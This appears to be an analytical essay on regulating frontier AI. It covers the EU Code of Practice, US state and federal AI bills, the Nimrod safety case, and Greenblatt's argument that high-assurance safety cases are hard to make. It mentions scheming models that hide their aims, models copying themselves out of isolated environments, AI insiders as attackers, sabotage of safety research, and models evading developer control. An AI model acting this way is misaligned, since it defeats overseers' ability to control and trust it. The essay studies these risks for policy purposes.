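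The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with severe risks. Every developer who signs the Code must consider at least four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model. For each risk, the developer must "estimate the probability and severity of harm". An expected-value argument uses both estimates, but the developer doesn't have to express them as numbers. It can give a single rating such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as unlikely and high-impact, or ranges of percentages and euros.

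A regulator can do more with numerical ranges than with a rating such as "moderate". If a developer puts the yearly chance of some disaster at 0.1–1% and the damage at €1–10 billion, the expected loss is between €1 million and €100 million a year. That range is wide, but the regulator can compare it with the cost of another safeguard.

Developers also decide how much risk is acceptable. For the four listed risks, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do and describe the safeguards each tier would need. CSET points out that fixing the criteria in advance stops a developer from relaxing them when a release is near. A developer can still revise its criteria between releases, but it has to record what changed and why.

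The chapter requires a developer to apply its criteria with a safety margin for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties". These include tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, safeguards that somebody might switch off, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. The chapter doesn't set the size of the margin. A developer whose forecasts had been wrong by up to a factor of five might divide its limit by five, for example from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 1 in 50,000. That margin would have been too small for the worst forecast in Williams and colleagues' study of replayed conversations, which was too low by a factor of about 21.

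If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It must then send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for going ahead, along with the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would fail. This is close to asking for the limits within which a guarantee holds. For example, a company whose payment agent uses a prefunded account would have to mention that the bank might start allowing overdrafts. If a listed condition comes true, the developer must update its report.

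### Fixed safeguards in the Code

The Code is more specific about protecting unreleased models from theft. Its measures include multi-factor authentication, encryption with at least 256-bit security, a register of every device that holds a copy of the model, and isolated environments that stop a model from copying itself elsewhere. A developer can substitute a different measure if it explains how the substitute achieves the same objective. An inspector can check most of these measures without estimating how likely a theft is.

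Developers must also name the attackers they intend to defend against. The minimum includes insiders, including AI models as well as staff, and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. This resembles a nuclear design basis, because the regulator has fixed a set of threats in advance. But developers use security reviews and simulated attacks to show that they can resist those threats, and these only sample what a real attacker might try.

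One of the chapter's eight examples of safety measures is techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees concerning the model's behaviour", but a developer can satisfy the Code without using such techniques.

Developers can avoid some of the work by comparing a new model with an older one. If the new model scores no higher on relevant tests, raises no materially different risk scenario and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk, the developer can treat it as "similarly safe or safer" and skip the outside evaluation. The comparison requires no new probability estimate, but its conclusion is only as good as the reasons for accepting the older model. Models on sale before the Code appeared can serve as the comparison without having gone through its process, if the developer knows enough about them and has no reasonable grounds to think their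 risks are unacceptable.

### Published frameworks and audits in American law

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that regulation should have frontier AI developers implement and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American example. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

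SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. These figures only determine which risks a developer's framework has to cover. The developer doesn't have to show that harm will stay below them, or that the chance of exceeding them is below any particular number. It chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes what it will do when a model reaches them. A company could therefore comply while running a high risk under a weak framework, or break the law by ignoring its framework when nobody was in danger.

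Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. How much an audit can establish depends on what the auditor checks. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to make 500 attempts to break a model's safeguards before each release. An auditor who finds 500 records of failed attempts has confirmed that the company kept its promise. By the rule of three, those records support a success rate below 0.6% for attacks of that kind, but the auditor may not have checked whether the attacks were any good.

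*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals before Congress in December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. It would also let CAISI, the government's AI standards centre, impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. Inspectors could check a fixed cap on computing power, but the cap would limit an input to development rather than the harm a model causes. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

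| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, under a binding Act | Risk estimates, a justified decision and security measures | The developer, in advance |
| California SB 53 | In force | Published framework and incident reports | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Published framework and faster incident reports | The developer |
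| Illinois SB 315 | Starts in January 2027 | Similar to California, with yearly audits from 2028 | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Evaluations, without binding federal standards | The developer, unless the government blocks the model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval before release | The government |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposed | Government tests and safety standards | The government |

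### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, most likely because fuel had reached a very hot air pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

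Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork to complete. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. The safety case rated fuel leaks as improbable, although the fleet was having about 40 a year. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading the reports.

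A regulator could have caught the error about fuel leaks by comparing the rating with the maintenance records. This would have required access to the records and a reason to look, but no special theory of safety cases. Haddon-Cave also criticised audits that examine only the process, and his warning applies to audits of AI frameworks too. However, the Nimrod was one failure, so it doesn't show how often safety cases mislead their reviewers.

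### What AI safety cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm a decision already made. They worry that AI developers who write the safety case only at release could produce this kind of case. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made certain decisions throughout its development, not because test aircraft didn't crash.

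A fuller record for biological and other mass-casualty weapons might explain that a model can help with such weapons partly because its training data includes relevant material, and that the developer can't remove all of it. The record would then show that the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and, because that training is imperfect, adds another safeguard, such as teaching the model to reason about safety rules before answering. It would also name the person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. With this record, a regulator can ask why the developer stopped reducing the risk when it did, which is hard to work out from test results alone.

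Feakins and colleagues also find gaps between claims and evidence. The cyberattack template that Barrett and colleagues studied includes the claim that the AI system poses no risk of novel attacks. It links evidence directly to this claim, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. In the payment agent example, a trial in which the bank refused one overdraft supports the claim that the bank will refuse every overdraft only if there is a reason to think the bank handles them all the same way.

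British safety law often requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In an invented example, a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would cause $10 billion in damage, so its expected cost is $1 million a year. A safeguard that halves the chance is worth $500,000 a year. If the regulator treats a cost of more than three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, the operator must pay up to $1.5 million a year for that safeguard.

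Feakins and colleagues suggest that this principle helps with existential risks, where the harm seems infinite and even a tiny probability of it would make the expected loss infinite. But if the harm really were infinite, no safeguard could cost too much, and the developer could never stop adding them. To apply the principle, someone also has to put a finite value on the harm or decide what probability is low enough to accept.

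They also criticise a suggestion by Clymer and colleagues that regulators should review "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, alongside safety cases. The original proponents of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and British defence authorities considered the idea and rejected it. Still, nobody with enough influence argued that the Nimrod aircraft was unsafe, so giving someone the job of arguing that a system is dangerous seems worth trying. Neither proposal has much direct evidence. Feakins and colleagues argue from practice in other industries and offer an illustrative safety case, but they don't test whether regulators make better decisions with one.

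### Limits and estimates from the regulator's side

Few studies have directly examined how regulators respond to guarantees and estimates, so any comparison of the two relies partly on inference from the rules regulators write and from cases such as the Nimrod.

A limit is easier to inspect and enforce. An inspector can try to reach the internet from inside a supposedly isolated test environment, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the AI model. If the connection works, the developer has broken the rule and can't defend itself by arguing that harm was unlikely. The same inspection works for the next model, even if its abilities are very different.

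But the regulator may have chosen the wrong limit. A plant can meet its flood standard and still be in danger from a higher wave, as Fukushima was. Encrypting a model's weights does not stop a user from getting dangerous help through the ordinary chat window. Fixed rules can also become outdated. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Freedman would prefer independent verifiers who are accountable for real outcomes.

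An estimate of risk can cover hazards for which nobody has found a workable limit. But the regulator then depends on the developer's data and judgement, and a clean record is weak evidence that the estimate is right. If a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and the true figure is 5%, there is still a 77% chance that five years will pass without one. If the safety case instead relies on a limit, such as a ban on network connections, an inspector might discover a violation in five minutes.

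Regulators could reduce this problem by asking for forecasts of events that are common enough to count. For example, a developer might predict that 2 in every 100,000 conversations will involve a minor kind of misbehaviour. Over 10 million conversations, that would be 200 cases. If monitors found 2,000, the regulator would have good reason to doubt the developer's other estimates. Accurate forecasts of common events would not prove that the developer's estimates of catastrophes were right, but they would give the regulator a record to examine. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports offer some support for this approach, because METR relied partly on evidence from outside the company's own argument.

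The burden of proof may matter as much as the type of claim. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Anthropic confirmed the draft and called its proposals sensible. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

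Uncertainty about a model's risk puts whichever side has to make the case at a disadvantage. The evidence might, for example, be consistent with a yearly chance of catastrophe anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20. A developer following the EU Code would then struggle to justify releasing the model, because the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable with a margin for uncertainty. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show that the danger was imminent, so it would struggle to block the release.

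### Can companies make high-assurance safety cases?

Even a regulator who demands a strong safety case may not get one. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in early 2025 that companies would probably be unable to make one for AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost all work done on a computer. He put their chance of success below 20% if they built such a system within four years. To succeed, a company would have to argue thoroughly, and in a way outsiders could audit, that its total chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime was below about 0.25%.

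Security is part of the difficulty. Greenblatt thinks the company would need to protect its models against the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable states, and he doubts that any company could do so within four years. The outside attackers in the EU Code's minimum are far weaker, with a budget of €1 million.

The company would also have to deal with scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. Greenblatt sees perhaps a 15% chance of a favourable situation in which the evidence lowers the estimated chance of scheming to about 3%. Reaching 0.25% would then take a further twelvefold reduction. Safeguards that work even against a hostile model might reduce the risk tenfold, which would still leave 0.3%, but he sees perhaps a 40% chance that the company could not achieve this with the resources it could spare.

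Greenblatt estimates that, under optimistic assumptions, earlier AI systems might add the equivalent of six years of safety research. But about five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to speed up research tenfold, and the company would first need to show that these systems weren't sabotaging the research.

Greenblatt doesn't expect companies to stop if they can't make the case, because a pause might last many years while competitors carried on. He also thinks a company more responsible than its rivals often shouldn't stop, since it could use its models to reduce the danger from others. Anthropic's current policy rests on similar reasoning.

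According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and would prefer that developers focus on collecting evidence. They reply that developers making a proper safety case collect evidence about risk throughout development, so his criticism applies mainly to cases written at the end. This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't make scheming any easier to rule out.

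Greenblatt accepts that a 5% limit would be more achievable than 0.25%, but thinks it would probably still require protection against the most capable states. A developer could instead seek approval for a narrower use, such as research in an offline datacentre with a person checking everything that leaves it. That case would be easier to make, but the restrictions could remove much of the commercial reason for building the system.

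The prediction also depends on governments doing little. Greenblatt acknowledged that greater optimism about regulation could change it, and the proposals now before Congress would let officials block a release. If officials did so whenever a safety case was inadequate, the developer would have to wait or build something safer. Developers in countries without such a rule would still be unaffected. Officials would also face pressure to approve weak cases, since rejecting one might delay a release by several years.
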